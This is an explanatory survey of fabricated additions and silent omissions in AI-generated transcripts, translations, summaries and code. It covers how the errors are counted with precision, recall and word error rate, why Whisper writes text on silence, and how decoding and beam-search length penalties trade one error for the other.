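# Fabricated Additions and Silent Omissions in AI-Generated Text and Code: Detection, Review Cost and Harm

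## The two kinds of error and how they are counted

Many AI systems turn a source into an output that people then use in its place. Speech recognizers turn recordings into transcripts, translation systems put text into another language, summarizers shorten long records, and coding models turn specifications into programs. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, can do much of this work. In all four settings, the output can contain something the source does not support or omit something it should have kept.

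An *addition*, or error of commission, is content in the output that the source does not support. Research papers often call it a hallucination or a fabrication. The category includes altered facts, so a transcript that turns 50 milligrams into 15 contains an addition. An *omission* is content that the source contains and the output should have kept, but did not. Some invented examples:

| Setting | Source | Output with an addition | Output with an omission |
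|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | "I take it at night" | "I take it at night with food" | "I take it" |
| Translation | "Die Sitzung beginnt am Montag um neun" | "The public meeting starts on Monday at nine" | "The meeting starts on Monday" |
| Clinical summary | A record listing asthma and a penicillin allergy | Asthma, penicillin allergy, diabetes | Asthma |
| Code generation | "Reject empty passwords and log each failure" | Code that also locks the account | Code that rejects empty passwords and logs nothing |

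Every omission in the table is silent, meaning that nothing in the output reveals it. "The meeting starts on Monday", for example, reads as a complete sentence even if something has been left out. A marked omission is a gap that the output declares, such as "[inaudible]" in a transcript. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into its error categories for professional translators. It separates omissions from text left in the original language, because a reader can see an untranslated phrase but cannot notice a missing one. Annotators also have nothing to highlight where text is missing. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), they click on a special "[MISSING]" word instead, and under the guidelines in *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024), they mark the omission in the original text.

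A marker for missing information can itself be wrong. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" in a clinical note wherever the consultation gave no information. If the patient did mention the matter, the marker is a false statement about the source, but it still shows a doctor where to look.

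Over-inclusion is a separate fault in which the output keeps material that the source supports but nobody needs, such as the patient's remarks about parking. It wastes the reader's time but is not fabrication.

Anyone counting these errors must also decide which text to check the output against. Many clinical tools first search a patient's record and pass only the retrieved passages to the model. A summary can then cover every retrieved passage and still lack a diagnosis that the search missed. In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) count that as an omission because they judge the output against the patient's complete data.

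### Precision and recall

Two ratios put numbers on the errors:

precision = statements the source supports ÷ all statements in the output

recall = facts worth keeping that the output covers ÷ all facts in the source worth keeping

Suppose a source has 10 facts worth keeping and the output makes 8 statements. The source supports 7 of them, and each of those 7 covers a different fact. The output has one addition and three omissions, so precision is 7/8 (0.875) and recall is 7/10 (0.70).

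Suppose an editor doubts two of the eight statements, the false statement and a true one, and deletes both. The remaining six are all supported, so precision rises to 6/6 and recall falls to 6/10. More generally, deleting a statement that has probability *p* of being right raises expected precision whenever *p* is lower than the precision of the rest of the output. In this example, it also lowers expected recall by *p*/10.

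An output that correctly states one of ten relevant facts and then stops has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. Early methods for checking long AI-written answers missed this problem because, as *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) points out, they mostly measured precision and neglected recall. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) tested how much this matters using Formula 1 timing data, from which software can derive a full list of the facts that an explanation of a racing decision should cover, such as pit laps, tire changes and finishing position. On Portuguese prompts, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six models (0.89, slightly ahead of the next model) but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts. It therefore had the lowest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. claude-sonnet-4-6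 had the highest F1 score, with lower precision (0.815) but much higher recall (0.84). On English prompts, however, grok-4.3 had the highest F1 score of the six.

F1 gives the two ratios equal weight, though the two kinds of error may not do equal harm. In the worked example, F1 falls from 0.78 to 0.75 after the editor's deletions, but whether the edited version is worse depends on which fact was lost.

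Roberts and colleagues connect the ratios to false positives (type I errors, which lower precision) and false negatives (type II errors, which lower recall). They concede that the fit is imperfect. A medical test gives one answer that is right or wrong, while a paragraph can contain several errors of both kinds.

Precision does not measure over-inclusion. If one of the seven supported statements in the example covered something trivial instead of one of the ten facts, precision would stay at 7/8 while recall dropped to 6/10. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a third score, conciseness, which is the share of summary sentences that match at least one key fact. The scores also depend heavily on the unit of counting. In the paper's illustration, only one of a summary's three sentences is free of factual error, for a faithfulness score of 33%, yet the summary matches three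 of the four key facts, for a completeness score of 75%, because a sentence with an error can still convey a key fact.

Published rates for the two kinds of error often look directly comparable but have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues had doctors review 450 AI-written notes of primary care consultations. The doctors checked each sentence of the note against the transcript, then searched the transcript for clinically relevant sentences that the note had left out. They found 191 hallucinated sentences among 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and 1,712 omitted sentences among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Omissions are a little over twice as common as hallucinations by these percentages, but about nine times as common when counted per note (about 3.8 omitted sentences against 0.4 hallucinated ones). Subtracting 3.45% from 100% does not give recall, because the denominator includes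 every sentence spoken, whether or not it belonged in a note. If only half of those sentences were clinically relevant, the notes missed 6.9% of what they should have kept.

### Deciding what matters

To judge an addition, a checker takes a statement from the output and looks for support in the source, which is enough when the source is clear. Judging an omission first requires deciding what the output should include, because a good summary leaves out most of its source on purpose. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023), a method for scoring omissions in summaries of medical conversations, calls hallucinations objective and omissions "matters of judgment". It gives the example of a patient who loves iceberg lettuce. Nearly every summary should leave that out, but it may be critical if the doctor suspects *Listeria*, a food-borne infection. Similarly, a trip to the mountains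 of Vermont is trivial unless someone is considering Lyme disease. Whether the same summary of the same conversation contains an omission therefore depends on what the doctor is trying to find out.

Counting omissions takes more judgment in some tasks than in others. A verbatim transcript should contain every word, so speech researchers can count missing words mechanically, as part of the word error rate. Code can usually be checked against the requirements listed in its specification. Translation needs somewhat more discretion. Popov and colleagues told their annotators not to mark every omission as an error, since a good translation often calls for "optimal" rather than maximum accuracy. For summaries, somebody has to list the content that matters.

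Researchers differ on who should decide which facts matter. Song and colleagues think people are best suited to it, because priorities in medicine differ from those in sales, but they let an LLM extract the key facts when no human list exists. For meeting summaries, the annotation guidelines in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) treat minutes written by a person as the authority on "what was worth recording". This makes scoring simple, but if the minute-taker forgot a decision, a system that also misses it is not penalized, and a system that reports it appears to have included something unimportant.

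Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use an LLM judge, a model prompted to grade text, to decide which facts an output should include. Their system collects facts from reference documents, and the judge gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for relevance to the question and one for how central it is to the topic. The system combines the ratings into an importance score and keeps the highest-scoring facts as a "should-include" list. Recall is the share of listed facts that the output covers. A weighted version divides the total importance of the covered facts by the total importance of all the listed facts.

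Weighting facts by importance can change recall substantially. Schumacher and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to critical facts and 0.1 to minor ones. If these penalties are used as weights in the worked example, and one of the ten facts is critical and the other nine are minor, weighted recall is 0.84 when three minor facts are missing and 0.37 when the critical fact and two minor ones are missing. Plain recall is 0.70 in both cases.

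People often disagree about what a summary should include. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine, 2026) traced which of roughly 3,800 clause-sized units in 32 English documents appeared in any of the five human-written summaries of each document. About 72% appeared in none, and the largest group of the rest appeared in only one. The summarizers agreed much better on which people and things to mention than on what to report about them. This was a pilot study, but raters also disagreed about completeness in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), which compared AI answers to clinical questions in eye medicine. Their agreement was almost perfect on whether an answer was accurate (a kappa of 0.856, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) but only fair on whether its list of possible diagnoses was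 complete (0.365).

Even when people agree on what is important, counting every omission may not be feasible. *FABLES* (2024), a study of book-length summaries, recorded only whether a summary had each type of omission, such as missing events or characters, because its annotators did not identify every omission. Omission rates from two papers are hard to compare unless both used the same list of important content, or at least the same rule for making one.

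### Borderline cases

A substitution is both errors at once. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, a metric for comparing structured data with text, sort facts into correct, incorrect, omitted and extra, and compute:

precision = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect + extra)

recall = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect + omitted)

Their example starts from five facts about Marie Curie. The text states three correctly, omits the year she died, and gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw. It also mentions her move to Paris and her husband Pierre, neither of which is in the data. Precision is 3/6 and recall is 3/5. The Krakow mistake lowers both, because the text contains a false birthplace and lacks the true one. The statements about Paris and Pierre are true, but they count as additions because an addition is any statement the source doesn't support.

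Deleting a single word can have the same effect as a substitution. If a record reads "the patient does not smoke" and the summary reads "the patient smokes", the system may only have dropped a word, but the result is a false statement and counts as an addition. The summary also loses a true fact. Asgari and colleagues classed 56 of the 191 hallucinated sentences in their study as negation errors, so such errors are not rare.

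Removing a qualifier can be counted as only an omission when the source still supports the remaining text. For example, shortening "severe pain" to "pain" leaves a claim that is true but less informative, whereas shortening "may have pneumonia" to "has pneumonia" creates a claim the source does not support.

Evaluators choose how strictly to count such partial losses. Schumacher and colleagues score a fact as omitted if any part of it is missing, including the "severe" in "severe pain". Under that rule, their system flagged a summary that recorded a patient's attempt at a low-salt diet but not the foods she was avoiding. A more lenient rule would have accepted the same summary and given it higher recall.

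Some omissions mislead without making any sentence false. Suppose a record shows that a patient took an antibiotic in March and stopped because of a rash. The sentence "Took an antibiotic in March" is fully supported, and a summary built from such sentences can have perfect precision. Omitting the rash lowers only recall, and only if the rash is on the list of facts the summary is expected to include.

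### Operator errors with the same names

Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated cues instead of one's own checking, uses "omission" and "commission" for mistakes by people. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which a person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A person makes a commission error when they wrongly follow the aid's advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both patterns in its discussion of automation bias.

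The two vocabularies can even give the same error opposite labels. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave medical students a simulated prescribing system whose safety alerts were sometimes wrong. They counted an omission error when a student failed to detect a harmful prescription, and a commission error when a student left out a safe medicine because of a false alert.

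Studies of AI medical advice use "commission" and "omission" in another way. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), commission means that a model recommends an inappropriate action, and omission means that it fails to recommend an appropriate one. Both are the model's own errors, but they are judged against good medical practice rather than a source text.

An output error can lead to an operator error of the same name. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and the doctor therefore misses the danger, the doctor's error is also an omission. If the summary includes a made-up diagnosis of diabetes and the doctor treats it, both errors are additions. If the doctor catches the false diagnosis, only the output error is left.

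## Speech recognition: invented words and dropped words

Speech recognition has a standard measure of error, the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with a correct one, called the reference, using as few edits as possible. It then counts the errors:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word. Here is an invented 20-word reference with two faulty transcripts:

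| Text | Deletions | Insertions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: "I took the tablets for a week and the pain went away but I got a rash and stopped them" | | | |
| "I took the tablets for a week and the pain went away but I got a rash and stopped them on my doctor's advice" | 0 | 4 | 4/20 = 20% |
| "I took the tablets for a week and the pain went away but I stopped them" | 4 | 0 | 4/20 = 20% |

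The two transcripts get the same score, although one contains medical advice that the patient never mentioned and the other leaves out the rash with no sign that anything is missing.

Dropped words can raise WER to at most 100%, the score of a recognizer that writes nothing, but invented words can raise it without limit. WER is undefined when nobody speaks, because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference, which is zero. Studies of silence and noise therefore report the share of recordings for which a system writes any text.

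The number of insertions is also a poor measure of how much a recognizer invents. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who said "ripped ocean jumper" and a transcript that read "Thank you." The alignment scores this as two substitutions and a deletion, with no insertions, although the whole transcript is invented. Insertions can also be counted when the recognizer has only garbled a word. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of deliberately corrupted audio, describes recognizers that break one word into several malformed pieces, and each extra piece counts as an insertion.

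WER also depends on which reference transcript is used. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven current recognizers on dictated messages. For the English messages, they kept both the script the speaker meant to dictate and a verbatim transcript of what was said, which differed in 85 of 106 messages. On speech recorded in a quiet room, Google's Gemini had a WER against the script of 6.9% by default and 3.9% in a mode that removes fillers and false starts. Against a verbatim transcript, the same removals count as deletions.

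### Why silence can produce sentences

The best-studied speech recognizer is OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022 and still widely used. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, eight times as many as its nearest open rival.

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. One part of the model, the encoder, converts each window into numbers that represent the sound. Another part, the decoder, writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on both the audio and the text so far:

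P(text | audio) = P(token 1 | audio) × P(token 2 | token 1, audio) × P(token 3 | tokens 1–2, audio) × …

When someone speaks clearly, the audio makes one token far more likely than the rest. Silence and noise give little evidence for any token, so the probabilities mostly reflect which text was common in training. For example, at the start of a silent window the decoder might give "thank" a probability of 0.30 and the marker that ends the text 0.25 (the numbers are invented). A system that always picks the most likely token writes "thank", even though the end marker was almost as likely. The next prediction depends on that word as well as on the silence, so "you" might get 0.95 and then the end marker 0.80, and the transcript reads "thank you" although nobody spoke.

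This procedure does not tie the length of the text to the amount of speech. The decoder can continue until the end marker becomes the most likely token, and repeating a phrase can become more likely once it has appeared, which is how loops start. In long recordings, Whisper can also use the text of one window as context for the next, so an error may spread to later windows.

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 40.3% of 301,317 recordings without speech. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". Credits for subtitle writers also recurred, which the researchers attribute to training on video transcripts. When they cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten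 seconds and 62.3% at thirty.

Published rates for the same model vary a lot, partly because researchers disagree about what to count. Zolkepli found that large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 recordings of room tone, but produced some text, sometimes only a period, for all 42.

### Why frame-by-frame designs tend to drop words

Other recognizers tie their output more closely to the timing of the audio. Those that use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) divide the audio into short frames, for example 50 per second. For each frame, the model picks a character or a "blank" independently of its picks for other frames. Software then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks, so the frames t, t, blank, e, n, n become "ten".

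A CTC transcript cannot have more characters than the audio has frames, and silence normally yields blanks. Faint speech can also yield blanks, so that "take ten milligrams" becomes "take milligrams", and the model has learned too little about language to restore a likely word. Dekel, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *NLE*, list word deletions among the typical errors of CTC, especially in noisy or ambiguous conditions. They use an LLM to edit the CTC draft, with empty slots between the words where it can insert missing ones.

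Like CTC, a transducer moves through the audio frame by frame and can output blanks, but it also uses the text it has already written. One might therefore expect its errors to be similar to CTC's but milder.

Measured error rates support this account for CTC. *Direct Acoustics-to-Word Models for English Conversational Speech Recognition* (2017) reports 2.7% deletions and 1.1% insertions for a CTC system on one set of telephone calls, and 4.7% deletions and 1.7% insertions on a harder set. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019) compared systems on French and found many deletions with CTC alone, but far fewer when the system combined CTC with an attention-based decoder, the type Whisper uses.

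The evidence on transducers is mixed. *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction* (2021) found that insertions made up a smaller share of errors, and deletions a larger share, for its transducer than for an attention-based model. But *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) reports very few deletions for its transducer. In *Can Generative Large Language Models Perform ASR Error Correction?* (2023), Whisper deleted 1.7% of words and a transducer 0.7%, with equal insertion rates of 0.8%. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), from the speech recognition company AssemblyAI, found that the company's transducer had 21% fewer runs of five or more missing words than Whisper large-v3. In both comparisons with Whisper, the transducer also had different training data, so these results do not isolate the effect of the design.

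The contrast is sharpest on badly damaged audio. In *TransferBreaker*, Whisper's errors were mostly insertions, and its word error rate reached 164.2% on Arabic. It transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. The CTC models mostly substituted and deleted words, although one still reached a word error rate of 171.0% on Portuguese by breaking words into fragments.

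Commercial speech recognizers can also insert or drop many words. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), which tested recognizers on clinical speech in India, reports deletion rates as high as 84% for Google's service in Kannada. Sarvam, an Indian system, had an insertion rate of 39.15% in Hindi. Notes written from such transcripts would be based on text that already contains these errors.

### From *Careless Whisper* to newer recognizers

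*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, is the best-known study of invented text in transcripts, though it tested a version of Whisper that is now old. The team took 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, from interviews with 437 people. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were controls.

The team ran the segments through OpenAI's service twice, in April and May 2023, expecting invented words to change between runs and real words to stay the same. They selected segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more tokens than the human transcript, then checked these by hand. In 187 segments, or 1.4%, Whisper had added phrases or sentences that nobody said. After one speaker's "pick the bread and peanut butter," Whisper added a recipe step about softened butter in the first run and one about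 egg wash in the second.

They judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Violent or sexual content and stereotypes appeared in 19%, false associations such as made-up names or illnesses in 13%, and false signs of authority, such as website links, in 8%.

Inventions appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from controls. The gap remained when the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other traits. Pauses probably explain part of it, since speakers with aphasia were silent for an average of 41% of the recording time, against 15% for controls. In a regression that included both silence and aphasia, a larger share of silence predicted inventions, while aphasia was only a weak predictor.

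The method missed invented text that was identical in both runs, so 1.4% is probably too low. It also did not test for omissions, because the team examined only transcripts longer than the human version.

By December 2023, Whisper still invented words in only 12 of the 187 segments. Services from five other companies invented none on these segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The comparison favored the competitors because the team had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed.

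Later studies found inventions in many other systems. Atwany and colleagues tested 20 recognizers on speech from different settings and used an LLM, GPT-4o mini, to judge which transcripts contained inventions. For Whisper large-v3, the rate was 0.3% on audiobooks and 15.4% on Supreme Court recordings. On medical consultations it was 4.5%, even though WER was almost the same as for the court recordings (19.2% and 18.8%). Across settings, the increase in inventions correlated strongly (0.91) with how far the speech differed from the audiobooks. These rates are rough, because on a set of poor transcripts the judge agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, and two annotators agreed with each other 71%.

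The same study found that two CTC models had the fewest inventions relative to their WER, but that does not make them safer. One of them, HuBERT, had a low ratio because it made so many other errors. On meeting recordings, the judge found inventions in 29.5% of HuBERT's transcripts and 10.1% of Whisper large-v3's.

*HALAS* (2026) is a dataset of text invented by speech recognizers and labeled by people. The systems include Whisper models and NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet, and all of them invented text on the dataset's recordings, at rates from 21.4% to 43.8%. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four recognizers built around LLMs on files that contained only noise, and they wrote text for 25.2% to 35.5% of the files. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that two other speech LLMs invented text at low rates on parliamentary speeches but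 at rates of up to 20% on noisier telephone calls.

### Decoding controls

Developers can reduce inventions without retraining the model, but most of the available controls can also remove or damage real speech.

A voice activity detector is a small separate model that identifies which parts of the audio contain speech, so that the system can drop the rest before recognition. Barański and colleagues added noises around short recordings of speech, and Whisper's transcripts contained loops or known stock phrases in 21.3% of cases, with a word error rate (WER) of 104.8%. A detector called Silero cut these figures to 0.2% and 8.0%. But when Mansoor and colleagues used Silero to filter whispered dictation before Whisper transcribed it, WER was 51.4%, compared with 10.1% when no audio was dropped. Their test used only 16 whispered messages from one person, but the difference is large enough to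 take seriously.

**No-speech threshold.** Whisper's decoder also gives a probability to a marker for silence, and a system can discard the text when this no-speech probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.6. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) found that large-v3 still produced text for 44.25% of a set of environmental sounds at that threshold. They then edited the decoder's internal activations to raise the no-speech probability. Applying the edit to every recording cut the rate to 1.50%, but in development tests the filter rejected 9.69% of real speech clips. When they applied it only where the no-speech probability was already at least 0.05, text appeared for 8.38% of the environmental sounds and the filter rejected 1.85% of the speech clips. They suggest flagging doubtful segments for review instead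 of discarding them, which would make any omission visible.

**Log-probability threshold.** Whisper's software also averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. An average below −1, equivalent to a typical token probability of about 0.37, suggests that the text is unreliable. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, reports that the no-speech probability alone was not enough to identify silence, so the developers combined the two thresholds. Requiring both keeps real speech that the model transcribes with confidence, but it also keeps confident inventions such as the "thank you" in the example above, which averages about −0.49. Adding the combined check lowered average WER on seven sets of long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%, but this figure does not show whether insertions or deletions fell.

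**Repetition check.** Repetitive text compresses well, so Whisper's software compresses each output and treats a ratio above 2.4 as a sign of a loop. Loops are rare but can add many errors. When Zolkepli excluded the roughly 1% of clips with loops from one model's results, its word error rate (WER) on real speech fell from 60.7% to 33.9%. The check can also flag genuine repetition, such as a speaker saying "no" eight times. When it flags an output, Whisper retries the transcription, which is less drastic than deleting the text.

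Barański and colleagues deleted looped text and a list of stock phrases, and WER fell from 104.8% to 17.1%. Their count of remaining inventions fell to zero, but only because they counted the same loops and phrases that the method removes. The method would also delete a listed phrase that a speaker really said.

Temperature controls how randomly the system picks tokens. Whisper starts at 0, where it always picks the most likely one, and retries at temperatures raised in steps of 0.2 whenever the text fails the log-probability or repetition check. Randomness can break a loop, but it can also introduce words with little support in the audio. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* reports that adding the retries did not change the word error rate on any of the seven test sets. The retries may explain why Koenecke and colleagues saw different invented text in each run despite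 setting the temperature to 0.

The same developers added one rule against omissions. Whisper sometimes skipped the first few words of a recording, so they required the first timestamp to fall within the first second. Average WER stayed at 10.0%.

Users may not get these protections. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a common program for running models, offers none of the three thresholds.

### Training against invention

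Another approach is to train the model on noise paired with empty transcripts. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that this fine-tuning cut inventions on non-speech audio by over 80% without losing accuracy on speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues instead adjusted the model's internal activations, which lowered the invention rate for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33% and slightly increased WER on speech.

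A model may start dropping words elsewhere even if its WER on ordinary speech changes little. Zolkepli therefore tested models for both invented and dropped words, using real recordings without speech for the first and synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper often invents for the second. Because the phrases are actually spoken in the synthetic recordings, the model should transcribe them.

Zolkepli also fine-tuned 33 matched pairs of large-v3 models. Both models in a pair trained on noise with empty transcripts, but only one also trained on spoken versions of the stock phrases. The added speech reduced inventions in 31 pairs, and in 32 pairs it increased the share of spoken phrases that the model recovered.

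| Model | Wrote words on recordings without speech | Recovered spoken phrases | WER on English audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Existing Malay fine-tune, trained with non-speech audio | 8.5% | 41.1% | 10.6% |
| Quietest new model without the spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% |
| Best new model with the spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

The two models in the table with the least output avoided most inventions by writing less overall. The Malay model wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase. The best new model made fewer errors of both kinds, but it still wrote words for almost half of the recordings without speech. The gain in recovered phrases may be partly artificial, because the training and test phrases came from the same speech synthesis process. The character error rate across 58 languages also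 rose from 0.305 to 0.398.

### Dropped words in current services

Most of this research aims to prevent invented words, and reports of dropped words are less common. Mansoor and colleagues report dropped words for services available in late 2026. Zoom's recognizer and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same word error rate on English dictation in a quiet room (7.4% and 7.3%). On whispered messages, Zoom's recognizer left out 28% of the words and OpenAI's left out 1%. Two AssemblyAI models left out about as many words as Zoom's.

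The researchers ran one open model, Qwen3-ASR, themselves. It lost 32% of whispered words, but only 6% after they made the speech detection in their setup less strict. Because all these messages came from one speaker, they repeated the test with recordings of 107 people whispering. The same four systems lost between 7% and 31% of the words, while six others lost under 2%.

Language settings caused even larger omissions. The researchers joined clips in two languages and set the systems to English only. Gemini, Deepgram and the researchers' own installation of Whisper left out the non-English part in 86% to 99% of these recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to between 33% and 46%. GPT-Live-Transcribe and two other systems left it out in at most 20% of recordings, even with only English selected. Nobody can recover the missing part if the audio has been deleted.

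## Machine translation: added and missing content

Translation models generate one token at a time, as Whisper does. Neural translation systems before LLMs searched for the whole translation with the highest score instead of just picking the most likely token at each step. The usual scoring method favored short translations.

### Why summed probabilities favor short output

Software scores a translation by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities. Each probability is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and every extra token lowers the total. Suppose a system is choosing between two translations of an instruction to a patient. The scores are invented, and each word counts as one token.

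| Candidate | Tokens | Total score | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One tablet" | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| "The patient should take one tablet every night" | 8 | −8 | −1 |

"One tablet" has the higher total, although the model gave each of its words a lower probability. The full translation scores higher once the system divides each total by the number of tokens, a correction called length normalization.

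Most of these systems used beam search, which extends several partial translations in parallel and keeps the best few at each step. A wider beam finds translations with higher total scores, but these tend to be shorter. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports that very wide beams gave worse translations than moderate ones.

### Length and coverage penalties

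Dividing the total by length creates the opposite risk. An extra token raises the average whenever its log-probability is higher than the average so far. If the five words "with a glass of water" were added to the full translation and contributed only −2 to the total, the average would rise from −1 to −0.77, even if the source contains nothing about water.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a milder length correction, combined with a penalty for source words that the translation seems to ignore:

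score = log P(Y | X) ÷ lp(Y) + cp(X, Y)

lp(Y) = (5 + |Y|)^α ÷ (5 + 1)^α

cp(X, Y) = β × the sum of log(min(aᵢ, 1)) over all source words i

Here X is the source, Y is the translation, |Y| is the number of tokens in Y, and aᵢ is the total attention that source word i receives. Attention weights measure how much the model draws on each source word as it writes a token, and the weights for each token add up to 1. A source word adds no penalty if its total is 1 or more, and a large penalty if its total is near 0. The developers choose α and β to set the strength of the two corrections.

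Google's engineers set both to 0.2. At that setting, the length correction alone changes the scores in the example to −3.88 and −6.85, so "One tablet" still scores higher. Suppose the source has eight words, and in producing "One tablet" the model gives two of them a total attention of 0.85 each and the other six 0.05 each. The coverage penalty is then −3.66, which lowers the score of "One tablet" to −7.54. If the full translation covers every source word, its score stays at −6.85 and it ranks first.

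Each setting invites a different error:

| Setting | What happens | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| α too low | Every extra token costs nearly its full amount | Omission |
| α too high | Predictable extra words raise the score | Addition |
| β too low | Ignoring a source word costs little | Omission |
| β too high | Source words that need no counterpart still demand attention | Addition |

The coverage penalty does not prevent additions. It does not apply to attention above 1, so a system can translate a phrase twice, or add words while attending to a part of the source it has already covered, without being penalized.

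Google's engineers measured the effect of the settings with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a reference translation. BLEU was 30.3 with neither correction, 31.4 at the best settings and 27.2 with α and β both set to 1. Too much correction was therefore worse than none, but these scores don't identify which errors caused the drop. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* found no further gain from a coverage penalty when the length correction was strong enough.

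Other systems add a fixed reward γ for each word, one of three corrections that *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) compares. In the example, the full translation scores highest when γ is above 0.67. But adding any token with a log-probability above −γ then raises the score, and at γ = 0.7 that means any token with a probability over about 0.5. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) describes a bounded version that adds the reward only until the translation reaches a length estimated from the source.

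### The empty translation

Beam search discards most candidates early, so it can miss the translation that the model scores highest. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) described an exact search, which always finds that translation. Adding tokens can only lower a translation's score, so their program could drop any partial translation as soon as its score fell below that of the best complete one found so far.

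In a test of an English-to-German translation model on 2,169 sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty for 51.8% of them, containing only the marker that ends the text. This happened almost every time for sentences longer than 40 tokens.

An invented example shows how an empty translation can score higher than a good one. Suppose the model gives the end marker a probability of only 1 in 3,000 at the start, for a score of about −8. A good 40-token translation in which every token has a probability of 0.78 scores about −10, because any particular sentence of that length is also very unlikely.

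Users never saw these empty translations because ordinary search failed to find them. Beam search with a beam size of ten missed the highest-scoring output for 57.7% of the sentences and never returned an empty translation. It achieved a BLEU score of 30.3, against 2.1 for exact search. A stronger model scored empty translations highest less often, for 25.8% of sentences.

Banning very short outputs did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the highest-scoring ones were still less than half as long as the source. With length normalization, exact search produced translations of roughly the right length, but its BLEU score on the subset of sentences they tested was slightly lower than that of plain beam search (36.4 against 37.0). They concluded that normalization corrects the length of translations but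 not the model's inaccurate scoring of their content.

LLMs usually pick or sample one token at a time without searching for the best-scoring whole translation, so length bias in search explains omissions better in older systems than in current ones.

### Translations detached from their source

Early neural systems also produced fluent text that had nothing to do with the source. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) calls this a detached hallucination. In one example, the English output for a German sentence about the need for rigorous inspections began "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination also repeats itself, as when a sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas became repeated phrases about the United States.

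When a translation model hallucinates, it relies mostly on the words it has already written, as Whisper does when it transcribes silence. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) provoked hallucinations by adding an unknown-word marker to the start of the output, and found that the model then largely ignored the source. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) found that a hallucinating model drew on a few source words and kept drawing on the same ones as it wrote. This pattern was a better sign of hallucination than how much the source influenced the model overall, relative to its earlier output.

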